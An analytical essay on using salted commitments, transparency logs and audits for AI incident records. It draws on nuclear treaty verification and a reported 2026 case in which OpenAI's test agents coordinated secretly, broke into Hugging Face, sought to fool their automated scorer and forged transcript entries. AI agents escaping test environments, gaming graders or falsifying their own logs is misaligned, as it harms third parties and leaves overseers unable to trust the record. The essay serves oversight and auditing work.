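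Reilly commits to each field of a record separately, so that the organisation can show a regulator one field without the others. Some fields are easy to guess because they have very few possible values. Whether a system handles sensitive personal data is almost a yes-or-no question, and the regions where it processes data come from a short list. Reilly therefore uses a new secret salt of at least 16 bytes for each field, so that opening one field does not expose the others to guessing.

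However, the draft seems to overstate the risk that remains after erasure. It warns that someone could still work out an easily guessed value from its commitment after the organisation erases the value and its salt. This is true only if a copy of the salt survives, for example in a forgotten backup.

The formula also has a small flaw. Reilly sets only a minimum length for the salt, so a publisher could still pass off the start of a value as the end of its salt. Verifiers should accept only 16-byte salts.

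A more serious limitation for incident records is that the draft bans prompts and model outputs from the register, even as commitments, to protect privacy. A developer could therefore use the register to record that an incident happened and describe its scale, but would have to commit to the transcripts elsewhere.

Reilly acknowledges that the register cannot detect a system that an organisation never registers, because the organisation produces no evidence about it. Under the draft, the operator should therefore sign a completeness attestation, ideally every quarter. The attestation states which parts of the organisation the register covers, how the operator looks for unregistered systems, what gaps it knows of and how many active systems it has registered. If an unregistered system is later found, readers can compare it with the attestation. They can also look for missing systems in spending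 records, network traffic or lists of staff accounts.

This approach makes sense for systems, which cost money and leave traces every day, but it is less useful for incidents. Because the attestation covers only the number of systems, a developer could register every model it runs, truthfully attest to the total, and still leave out half of its incidents.

### An independent custodian

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies the standard to the actions of individual agents. The first version appeared in April, and the IETF page lists a revision dated 12 October. In the April version, an agent's operator must sign one record for every "material action", such as a payment, a contract, access to regulated data or a hard-to-undo change to an outside system. The operator sends the record to an evidence custodian within five minutes of capturing it. The custodian checks that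 the record follows the previous one in a hash chain and returns a receipt.

The custodian must be independent of the operator and have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. Emirdag states that the protection against tampering is void if one organisation is both operator and custodian. Reilly instead lets an organisation run its own register and relies on outside anchors. For incident records, an independent custodian seems better, because a developer would have only a few minutes to rewrite the latest entries. The custodian would also hold the full sequence if the developer later presented a truncated one.

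Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who collude can invent, suppress or change records without readers noticing. Witnesses would make it harder for them to change old entries, and an operator could also register each record with two custodians. Neither measure would reveal an action that the operator kept from everyone. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, has a stake in the idea. Emirdag (2026) publishes the record format under an open licence in *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* but keeps the company's own append-only chain and key management proprietary.

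Some of the draft's claims are too strong. Emirdag argues that a gap in the records' sequence numbers would be evidence of suppression even if an attacker controlled the software that captures the records. But a gap appears only if a record is suppressed after it gets a number. An attacker who suppresses it earlier can number the remaining records consecutively.

Emirdag also says that the hash chain gives the same structural guarantee as an inclusion proof in a Merkle tree. The chain does fix each record's position, but to connect an old record to today's head, a verifier needs the hashes and timestamps of the records between them. For a million records, that is about 40 megabytes, compared with 640 bytes for an inclusion proof. Without those values, the verifier can rely only on the custodian's signature.

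A worse problem is that the redaction receipts, unlike Reilly's salted fields, use unsalted hashes. When an operator removes a sensitive field before signing, it leaves a receipt containing the field's name, the time, the redaction policy and a SHA-256 hash of the original value. The receipt is meant to let an authorised person check the value later without the custodian receiving it. But because there is no salt, anyone who can read the record, including the custodian, can recover a value that is easy to guess, such as a ten-digit account number or a yes-or-no credit decision.

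Neither draft prevents an agent from acting first and leaving the operator to decide afterwards whether to record the action. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual draft, partly addresses this. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, it requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message or writing to a database. Every record is also marked as written before, during or after the action. A dishonest operator can mislabel a record, so the rule would be much stronger if a gateway blocked the action until it received a receipt from an outside party.

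### No browser for incidents

Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, which makes those certificates useless to their owners. None of these designs for AI records has an equivalent means of enforcement. If a developer doesn't log an incident, its models still run, its customers still pay, and it may avoid some bad publicity.

Birkholz and colleagues recognise that issuers can refuse to register statements or register only some of them. They advise readers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service the readers trust. This puts pressure on issuers to register statements they want readers to believe, such as a software supplier's claim that its product passed a security test. It puts no pressure on a developer that stays silent about an incident, because that developer isn't asking readers to believe anything.

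A regulator, insurer or large customer could adopt a similar rule and ignore any incident report that lacked an early receipt. The developer would then have good reason to register every report it might later want to rely on, but no more reason than before to write a report about an incident that nobody else had noticed. To change that, a rule would have to attach consequences to the omission itself, such as the penalties in reporting laws, and somebody would have to be able to discover the omission.

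Certificates have an advantage here too, because each domain's owner knows which certificates it requested and can recognise a false one. Outsiders can do a similar check for some AI incidents. If an agent breaks into another company's server, that company can look for the incident in the developer's log and complain if it isn't there. But if the agent disables a monitor inside the developer's own network, probably only the developer's staff will know.

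DigiNotar was in a similar position in 2011. It discovered the intrusion in July and kept quiet for more than a month. Under today's rules, browsers would have refused the forged Google certificate unless the intruders had logged it. But DigiNotar could have kept selling certificates without logging any account of the break-in.

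## Opening part of a record: committed declarations of nuclear warheads

Often only part of an incident record is sensitive. A developer might be able to publish the date and severity of an incident but have to wait to release a customer's name and the details of an exploit. Nuclear powers have a harder version of this problem, because an enemy could use a full list of a country's warhead locations to choose targets.

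American and Russian negotiators have mostly avoided such lists. Under START I, signed in 1991, the two sides counted each missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads but did not limit those in storage. No agreement has covered shorter-range, "nonstrategic" warheads (Pomper, Alberque and colleagues, 2022). The US government thinks Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 of them.

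In 2005 the National Academies suggested in *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a report on monitoring, that each country write one record per weapon and hand over a hash of each record. The other country could then ask to see selected records and check them by visiting the site. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, turned this idea into a working prototype that also tracks each warhead's history and lets a country reveal single fields of a record. The prototype is meant for a treaty that nobody has yet negotiated, and in January Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, expected that even a successor to New START could take years.

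### A passport for each warhead

Each country publishes commitments to its own records and verifies those of the other. When something happens to a warhead, such as a move or a repair, its owner adds an update to its "passport". Each update has eleven fields, including the time, location, status, operation, staff responsible and identifiers of replaceable parts. The last field, the previous hash, contains the commitment to the same warhead's preceding update.

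The owner commits to update i in five steps:

1. It derives a salt for each field j from its secret key k, as σᵢⱼ = PRF(k, (i, j)). PRF is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.
2. It hashes each salt together with the value of its field.
3. It builds a Merkle tree from these hashes. The root is the commitment, Cᵢ.
4. It generates a zero-knowledge proof that the update follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules.
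5. It sends Cᵢ and the proof to the other country, which checks the proof and stores the commitment.

The owner can recompute any salt from k, so it needs to store only that one secret. But the numbering must not restart with each passport, or two warheads would share salts.

Neither country trusts the other's hash standard, so Perry and Zhukov place a SHA-256 digest beside one from the Russian GOST family. A cheat would need a pair of inputs that collides under both functions, so the commitment stays binding if either function is sound. Secrecy depends on both functions, because if one leaked part of its input, the combined value would leak it too. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) refers to more elaborate combinations that keep each property, binding or secrecy, as long as at least one of the functions has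 it.

The rules in step 4, such as those on permitted locations and plausible journey times, can reveal some missing updates. If only a transport can change a warhead's location, a country that leaves out a journey from Texas to North Dakota cannot prove that its next update is valid, even if that update is truthful. When a country has an innocent reason for breaking a rule, it has to open that reason at once. In one of Perry and Zhukov's scenarios, a blizzard adds 24 hours to a Russian rail journey that should take 72 to 80 hours. Russia flags an exception, opens the explanation and leaves the other fields closed. The United States can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission.

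### A repair at Pantex

Another scenario follows a routine repair at Pantex, the American assembly plant in Texas:

1. The United States marks a warhead as inactive and sends Russia a commitment, Cᵢ, with its proof.
2. When the repair is finished, it sends a second commitment, Cⱼ. It may have sent many others in between, and Russia cannot tell which belong to the same warhead.
3. At an agreed interval, Russia picks Cⱼ and asks for the operation and the location.
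4. The United States opens those two fields and the previous hash, and supplies the other hashes that Russia needs to recompute the root.
5. Russia recomputes the root and compares it with Cⱼ.

Russia has now learned more than the United States disclosed in the opened fields. The previous hash equals Cᵢ, so both commitments concern the same warhead. From the treaty's rules, Russia can infer that the warhead was already inactive and at Pantex at the time of Cᵢ, although every field of Cᵢ is still closed. Russia also knows when each commitment arrived, so it can estimate how long the repair took without seeing either time field.

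Links can also expose part numbers. Suppose the United States opens an update recording that staff removed a part, and the battery field is empty but the tritium field contains an identifier. Russia can infer that the closed update before it had the same tritium identifier and some battery. Russia still does not know which warhead this is unless the opened links lead back to the warhead's first commitment.

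The salt on the previous hash prevents Russia from finding links between commitments by itself. Without it, Russia could take the hash of that field from the opening of a neighbouring field, hash every earlier commitment and look for a match. Perry and Zhukov accept that satellite observations could still help Russia guess which commitments belong together.

Closed links also hide forks, in which a country writes two different successors to the same update. The other side would notice a fork only after it had opened the previous hash in both successors. In incident records, closed links would let a developer prepare both a frank follow-up and a mild one. A developer should leave links open unless it has a strong reason to hide which updates belong to one incident.

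### What the prototype costs to run

Perry and Zhukov tested the prototype on 92 Russian and 59 American cases. They invented the passports but modelled them on real practice with help from retired US defence staff. The average times on rented cloud computers were:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Commit to an update | 0.16 seconds |
| Prepare and generate the zero-knowledge proof | 37 minutes |
| Check that proof | 0.02 seconds |
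| Prepare an opening | 0.6 seconds |
| Check an opening | 0.08 seconds |

They estimate that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take up 22.3 gigabytes, and conclude that the system is practical. It probably is for a nuclear power, though at 37 minutes per proof, 10,000 updates a day would keep about 260 of the test machines busy. The delay matters more, because a country that waits for the proof before sending the commitment has 37 minutes to reconsider the update. It would be better to send the commitment first.

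The choice of hash function accounts for much of the computation the proofs require. Perry and Zhukov note that a proof about one Merkle leaf needs roughly 826,000 constraints with SHA-256 but only about 4,050 with Poseidon, a function designed for such proofs. A developer could also leave out the proofs, since nobody has agreed rules for how one incident update must follow from another. The field-by-field commitments work without the proofs and take a fraction of a second.

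### Six fields, three opened

The same technique is already an internet standard for digital credentials, *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, November 2025). It lets someone prove their date of birth without showing their address. The ISO format for mobile identity documents works in much the same way, and *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026) explains that each field the holder withholds leaves only a salted digest.

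Suppose a developer commits in October to an incident record with six fields and opens three of them in March:

| Field | Value | In March |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Date | 14 October | Open |
| 2. Severity | 2 out of 5 | Open |
| 3. Outcome | Agent reached an outside server; staff stopped it within the hour | Open |
| 4. Exploit | How the agent left the test environment | Closed |
| 5. Affected party | Name of the server's owner | Closed |
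| 6. Earlier warnings | Staff dismissed three similar alarms that week | Closed |

For each field, the developer computes fᵢ = H(saltᵢ ‖ nameᵢ ‖ valueᵢ), using a fixed rule to mark where each part ends. The commitment is c = H(f₁ ‖ f₂ ‖ f₃ ‖ f₄ ‖ f₅ ‖ f₆). In March the developer releases the first three fields with their salts, but only the hashes f₄, f₅ and f₆ for the other three. A verifier computes f₁, f₂ and f₃, joins all six hashes in order, hashes the result and compares it with c.

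If the values match, the developer has not changed the date, severity or outcome since October. It also cannot change the closed fields, because any later opening has to produce f₄, f₅ and f₆. But, as with a skipped record in a chain, the verifier cannot tell whether those fields contain anything. The verifier also cannot check whether the severity rating is reasonable given the closed fields.

The developer must decide how to divide the record before committing to it. If the owner's name also appeared under "Outcome", the developer could not open that field without revealing the name. It could commit separately to an edited version, but readers could not check that version against the original. A transcript should therefore have at least one hash per message, with names hashed separately.

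A Merkle tree keeps the openings of a long transcript short, as it does in a transparency log. However, *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (2025) notes that the length of a Merkle proof can reveal a range for the number of fields. In a balanced tree, a proof with ten hashes would mean there are between 513 and 1,024 fields.

A government office usually writes a credential and a citizen chooses which fields to show, but a developer does both for an incident record. Fett and colleagues call collision resistance desirable but not essential for the uses they anticipate. That standard would be too weak for a publisher that commits to its own records.

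Their standard also hides the names of closed fields and recommends decoy digests where the number of fields would reveal information. An incident scheme should usually publish the list of field names in advance instead, so that readers would know that the developer had kept "Earlier warnings" closed and could ask why. Readers should also get the opening directly from the developer, because under the standard's basic format anyone who passes it on can remove an opened field without invalidating the rest.

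### Genuine fields, wrong impression

Someone who reads the three open fields will probably conclude that the developer's safeguards worked, but the sixth field suggests that staff had ignored the problem for a week. The developer has not falsified anything, and it could defend each closed field, perhaps by saying that the warnings were part of a personnel matter.

Perry and Zhukov's scheme reduces this risk because the verifier chooses which fields to open. A developer could give a similar right to a regulator, who would read sensitive fields in confidence and state publicly whether they change the account given by the published fields. The developer could also name, before any incident, the few fields that it may keep closed. Neither measure helps if the form has no field for earlier warnings.

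Readers of incident records can draw the same kind of inferences that Russia can draw at Pantex. If an April update gives the severity as "unchanged, 4", it reveals the severity in a closed March update. If a hospital reports an outage at 15:00 and a commitment appears in the developer's log at 15:20, readers may guess the name in field 5. A developer should check what each opening would reveal when combined with everything already public, including the rules that connect one update to the next.

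### What inspectors can count

Inspectors have to count warheads on site to find out whether a declaration is true. The National Academies give the example of a country that declares four warheads on each of 500 missiles but secretly puts eight on 100 of them. Inspectors who check ten missiles at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one violation. The formula is P = 1 − C(400,10)/C(500,10), where C(n,10) is the number of ways to choose ten missiles from n. After a second year of inspections, the chance rises to 99%.

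Inspections like these check the declared missiles, but not whether the country has others elsewhere. To address that problem, Philippe and colleagues draw a grid over a map of North Korea. The grid has 151,200 points, a little over a mile apart from north to south, and each point has a leaf in a Merkle tree. The leaf commits either to a description of a nuclear site or to the statement that there is none. Only 100 to 200 leaves would describe real sites, but nobody could tell which ones.

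If the United States suspects a site at some location, it names the coordinates, and North Korea has to prove whether it declared a site there. If it did, inspectors visit later, and if not, a special inspection follows. This gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start, provided it expects the United States to find undeclared sites and will actually let inspectors in.

A developer could use a calendar in place of the map. A developer with twelve AI systems would commit to 12 × 365 = 4,380 entries a year, each containing either an incident report or the words "no incident", and anchor them daily. A company that found traces of an agent on its server could name the date and the system and ask the developer to open the entry. If the entry read "no incident", the company could compare its server logs with a signed denial. This seems better than a plain list of incidents, which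 would give the company no signed denial to check if the developer had left the incident out.

### Who could inspect for incidents

Companies can check only the incidents that affect them. Evaluators could check the rest by working inside the developer's offices, choosing sessions at random and comparing the raw logs with the committed records. Random checks work for missiles because a country has to cheat on many of them to gain much, but they could easily miss a few concealed incidents. If a developer runs 10,000 agent sessions in a month and conceals a serious incident in one, an evaluator who reads 100 sessions has a 1% chance of finding it. Even with 20 concealed incidents, the chance of finding at least one is about 18%. Evaluators would do better to pick sessions with alarms, unusual network traffic or sudden stops.

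Cloud providers and network operators hold records that the developer cannot edit. These records could show that a job ran on a certain night or that a machine contacted an outside address, but they would seldom show why. Perry and Zhukov describe a similar limit on satellites, which can detect movement but cannot tell nuclear from conventional equipment. If a developer owned its data centres, fewer outsiders would hold such records.

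Inspectors can check a declared warhead by opening its bunker, but an AI incident leaves only logs, damage and people's memories, and the developer may control most of these. States also need accurate inventories for their own safety, because a lost warhead could be stolen. Perry and Zhukov argue that this need, together with foreign surveillance, makes keeping a second, false database unattractive. Developers need accurate logs to fix their systems, but they have much less reason to keep the evidence once they have fixed a fault.

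The total is the hardest part to carry over to AI incident records. Even for warheads, it requires a definition of what counts. The National Academies ask, for example, whether to include partly assembled weapons and test devices. In 1991 and 1992, the United States and Russia made informal pledges to withdraw many nonstrategic weapons, without agreed definitions or detailed data. When some people later accused Russia of redeploying such weapons, Russia denied it, and there was no agreed way to settle the matter.

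Incidents are much harder to count consistently than warheads. If an agent tries a forbidden connection 40 times and succeeds once, a developer could report 40 incidents, one, or none if it considers the connection harmless. So two honest developers could declare totals of 5 and 500 for similar behaviour.

It may be more useful to declare totals of events that take less judgement to count, such as monitor alarms, blocked connections and emergency stops. Evaluators could compare these totals with the counters in the monitoring software, then apply their own definition of an incident to the underlying records. The totals would still depend on what the developer monitors, so a developer with no monitor on a system could truthfully declare zero alarms for that system.

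## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: staged disclosure without commitments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit known flaws in software, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged messages through a shared software repository, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research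 model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

The public account of those few days took almost six weeks to appear. Neither company appears to have published hashes of its records during that time, so readers who compare the first version with the last must rely almost entirely on the companies' word that the underlying records did not change.

### The account from 16 July to 26 August

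Hugging Face published the first notice on 16 July, before it knew who had attacked it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that the notice reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials, and that Hugging Face was still assessing the effect on customers and partners.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

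Hugging Face followed with a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. Dubach added up its daily totals and got 17,613 actions by the agents, from the first recovered action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The reconstruction ran to 23 printed pages. OpenAI, which had contributed to it, added seven bullet points to its own 21 July post and promised more "in the coming weeks", according to Fortune (2026).

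In early August, OpenAI staff said in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents in training had used unauthorised message boards since May, two months before the previously disclosed start of events. They also disclosed that agents had continued to attack OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August moved the start earlier again, to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the repository that later served as a message board. The report also said that an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, and that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights another new detail, that the agents had been able to read 956 secrets stored in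 OpenAI's systems. It is unclear whether any law required OpenAI to disclose all this, since The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that European reporting rules may not cover the main model.

One change in OpenAI's account looks like a correction. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI had previously described the unreleased model as more powerful than GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI called it "comparable in scale" in both the technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both descriptions may be accurate, since a model can be more capable without being larger, but anyone who took the first to mean a much larger model was mistaken.

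Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research published their report on the same day. It contained the first independent estimates of how many agents took part and a long account of how they cooperated. Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and that this one was far more revealing. In explaining the attack, OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

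The two companies' timelines may also conflict. In Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents first ran a command with full privileges on an outside machine at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. In OpenAI's table, they first gained such privileges at 11:34, on a machine hosted by Modal, a cloud provider. If both entries refer to the same machine, the accounts differ by about seven and a half hours.

An account can grow for innocent reasons as an investigation goes on. But a reader who sees a new date or description cannot tell whether the company found new evidence, released more of what it already had, or changed the evidence.

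### How the evidence reached the investigators

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the terms on 29 July. The investigators would answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI had chosen. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They could ask for data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

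On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more when the investigators asked for broader data. It had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To test how much the set covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the agent that wrote each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

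OpenAI, the company under investigation, had therefore selected the evidence for the early drafts, which left out most of the relevant activity. The investigators noted this limitation in the drafts. They had proposed a broader set of evidence on 3 August, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because a full reconstruction would take much longer. OpenAI changed its mind after the test.

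On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts. The investigators already had some of these, and their total rose to about 1,300. This time the selection rule was simple. OpenAI included every ExploitGym transcript from the two models between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the main message board. The investigators had suggested a similar search, and they could work out what it would miss.

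They repeated their test and traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to an agent in the set. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, though with such a small sample the result is compatible with coverage from about 86% to 97%. The test also sampled only messages in OpenAI's copy of the board, so it cannot measure the activity of agents that never used the board or find messages deleted before OpenAI made the copy.

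OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign of redaction, but they had no earlier copy to compare with the files they received. Many transcripts were also missing small parts, usually because the agent's computing environment had reset and erased its recent history, and some seemed to end too early.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the action times in the time available, so the investigators estimated them from clock readings that happened to appear in the transcripts. They checked the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the times on either side. The median error over about 139,000 checks was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

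OpenAI says it copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI made its copy. The investigators think it unlikely that they did, because the agents had little reason to and had failed whenever the investigators saw them try, but the investigators received no transcripts from those last days and could not check. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The date alone does not show whether OpenAI copied the board before or after disabling them.

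OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the finished report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report had more than a hundred. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about what to write.

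The investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtle false entries in the transcripts, that agents had edited the message board, or that agents had changed stored transcripts after 13 July. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

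### False entries and altered files

In September a post on the forum LessWrong argued that neither report can prove that its transcripts were complete, that no entry had changed, or that a recorded command was the one that ran. This is right, and Wijk and colleagues concede most of it. But the post also claims that their findings prove a statement in OpenAI's report false.

Some of the agents tried to change what their transcripts showed. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, that contained a false record of an action. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments.

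Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different copy of the record than the investigators received. OpenAI also limits its statement to attempts it observed. It probably knew about the 96 transcripts, because it received a draft with the new findings a week before it published. However, the investigators' best guess is that a model grading the agents' conduct would have read transcripts like theirs. If so, OpenAI's statement is wrong. The contradiction is not proved, but it looks real enough that OpenAI ought to explain which logs it meant.

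The disagreement is easier to follow if we distinguish transcripts that were false from the start from those changed later. The logging system accurately stored the 96 transcripts, but they described something that had not happened. The investigators found no case of an agent successfully changing a stored transcript. A hash made at capture exposes only later changes, so all 96 would have passed a check in August.

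Some of the post's other complaints are less fair. It says that the investigators tested their estimated times against exactly 20 that OpenAI retrieved, but leaves out the 139,000 checks they made themselves. It also says that they received only what OpenAI chose to share, but doesn't mention that the last set came from a search much like the one they had proposed.

The post also overlooks other companies' records when it says that there is no way to verify any of this. Hugging Face had its own logs, and on 20 July it told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the network name of OpenAI's repository and an account the agents had used for storage. Anyone with access to both companies' logs could check many of the agents' actions against Hugging Face's record, but not what the agents did inside OpenAI.

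On 13 July, agents using 19 names posted public keys to the message board, and the investigators counted 429 messages signed with the matching private keys. Checking the signatures would reveal whether anyone without the private keys had later changed those messages, but not whether any messages had been deleted. The signed messages make up fewer than 1% of the roughly 63,000 on the board.

The post proposes that a program outside the agent's control sign each action when recording it and link the records in a hash chain. This is a good idea because it deals with both false entries and later changes, but the program would have to run on a separate machine. According to OpenAI, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its test environment on 9 July, so it could have used any signing key stored there.

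### What commitments would have settled

If both companies had made salted commitments to their records as they created them and anchored those commitments with an outside service, readers could have checked each release against them.

| Release | What the company could have committed to | What a match would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's notice, 16 July | Its server logs, on the same day | The logs behind the 27 July reconstruction had not changed since the notice |
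| OpenAI's admission, 21 July | The copy of the message board made the day before | The investigators received that same copy |
| Black Hat talk, early August | Training transcripts, in May | The records of the first message board dated from May |
| OpenAI's report, 26 August | The staff's notes on the alert, on 27 June | Nobody had rewritten the notes with hindsight |
| METR and Redwood report, 26 August | Every transcript at capture, and an index of all the runs with a count | The transcripts had not changed since July, and the investigators had received a known share of them |

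A commitment to Hugging Face's logs would have been useful because the company's circumstances changed between its two releases. By 27 July, it knew who the attacker was, and OpenAI had contributed to its account. If both companies had committed to their logs before they first shared findings on 20 July, an auditor examining the possible conflict between their timelines for 9 July could be sure that neither had since changed its logged times to match the other's. The auditor would still have to check whether both timelines referred to the same machine.

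OpenAI already had a copy of the message board, so it could have published a commitment to it on 21 July with almost no effort. Readers would then know that OpenAI had fixed the contents eight days before it agreed terms with the investigators. But the commitment would not reveal a message that an agent had deleted on 19 July.

Only routine anchoring would have covered the training transcripts behind the Black Hat talk and the notes from 27 June. The notes are perhaps the records readers would most like to see. OpenAI's account of that day is a few sentences that it published two months later. If it had committed to the notes at the time, it could now release them with staff names withheld, and readers could see how much the people on call understood when they let the test continue.

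The transcripts are the clearest case. With hashes anchored in July, the investigators could have checked each of the 1,300 files in August. A match would have replaced OpenAI's attestation as evidence that no agent or staff member had edited the file in between. One of the investigators' AI assistants also falsely reported differences between two sets of transcripts. By comparing hashes, the investigators could have found out in seconds whether any file in both sets had changed.

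Entry counts anchored at capture would also have shown how much each transcript had lost to resets. Instead, the investigators had to estimate the loss across all agents, which they put at 3–4% of activity. They could have recovered the missing entries only if OpenAI had kept a copy outside the agent's environment.

### The share that investigators received

Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. A committed index would have given the exact number. If there were 30,000, the first 285 transcripts were about 1% of the total and the final 1,300 about 4%.

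These percentages look worse than they are, because most agents never found the message board. The index would have been more useful for random sampling. The investigators could have sampled the remaining 28,700 runs and asked OpenAI for those transcripts, to check whether its search had missed any agents that took part. OpenAI could not have dropped a run that reflected badly on it, because it would have committed to the list in July.

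Even so, finding nothing in a random draw of 300 would not have ruled out, at 95% confidence, that more than 280 runs were relevant. It would be better to run an agreed search over every transcript in the index while an investigator watches, and to use the random draw to test whether the search works.

An index also cannot show that it lists every run, so OpenAI could still have left some tests out of it.

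Commitments were still possible in August. On their last day at OpenAI, the investigators could have computed a single salted hash of all the transcripts and the copy of the message board, and printed it in their report. The hash would not have provided any evidence about July, but any later investigator could have used it to confirm that OpenAI was showing them the same evidence. OpenAI can still publish such a hash.

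The investigators could also have committed to their own drafts. They sent OpenAI six versions between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI replied with comments or redactions four times. If the investigators had published a salted hash of each version before sending it, a regulator with the power to demand the drafts could later have verified them and seen what changed after each of OpenAI's replies.

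## Entries that were never committed: a proof and a test

If OpenAI left a test run off a committed index, there would be no hash of that run for anyone to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that cryptography on the publisher's own entries cannot rule out such an omission.

### Three verdicts

Zhao starts from claims that companies make about their AI agents, such as "a person approves every external email". An auditor can check such a claim only if it comes with four things: a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, obtainable records with named writers, and a rule for deciding. For a claim that every action met the policy, the rule allows three verdicts:

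- **Supported**: the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and every one complied.
- **Contradicted**: the records establish that at least one authentic action in scope broke the policy.
- **Undecidable**: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the one that is missing.

In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a firm's agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email is "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it.

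### Two histories with the same records

The proof compares possible histories of the same period. The audited party writes and signs its own log. It may omit actions, but Zhao assumes it never invents them. An independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one in any possible history.

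Suppose two histories leave the auditor with identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule has to give the same answer for both. "Supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong for one of the histories, so a sound rule must answer "undecidable".

The first corollary assumes that, whatever happened, one more violating action could have taken place without changing the independent records that the rule uses. A sound rule then never returns "supported". If the claim is false, that answer would be wrong. If the claim is true, suppose one violating action is added and the audited party leaves it out of its log. The claim is now false, but the log and the independent records are unchanged, so a rule that returned "supported" before would return it again, wrongly.

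Another corollary covers cryptographic checks. Signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints (chain heads that an outside party holds) all depend on the entries that the audited party submits. The omitted action isn't among those entries, so every signature and checkpoint still verifies.

The same argument applies to a developer that says "these are all our incidents this year". Suppose it has committed to twelve records, linked them in a chain and anchored the head every day.

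| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 12 | 13 |
| The thirteenth | None | An agent disabled a monitor inside the developer's network on 9 May |
| Entries in the register | 12 | The same 12 |
| Head on 31 December | h₁₂ | h₁₂ |
| Signatures, anchors and count | All valid | All valid |
| "These are all our incidents" | True | False |

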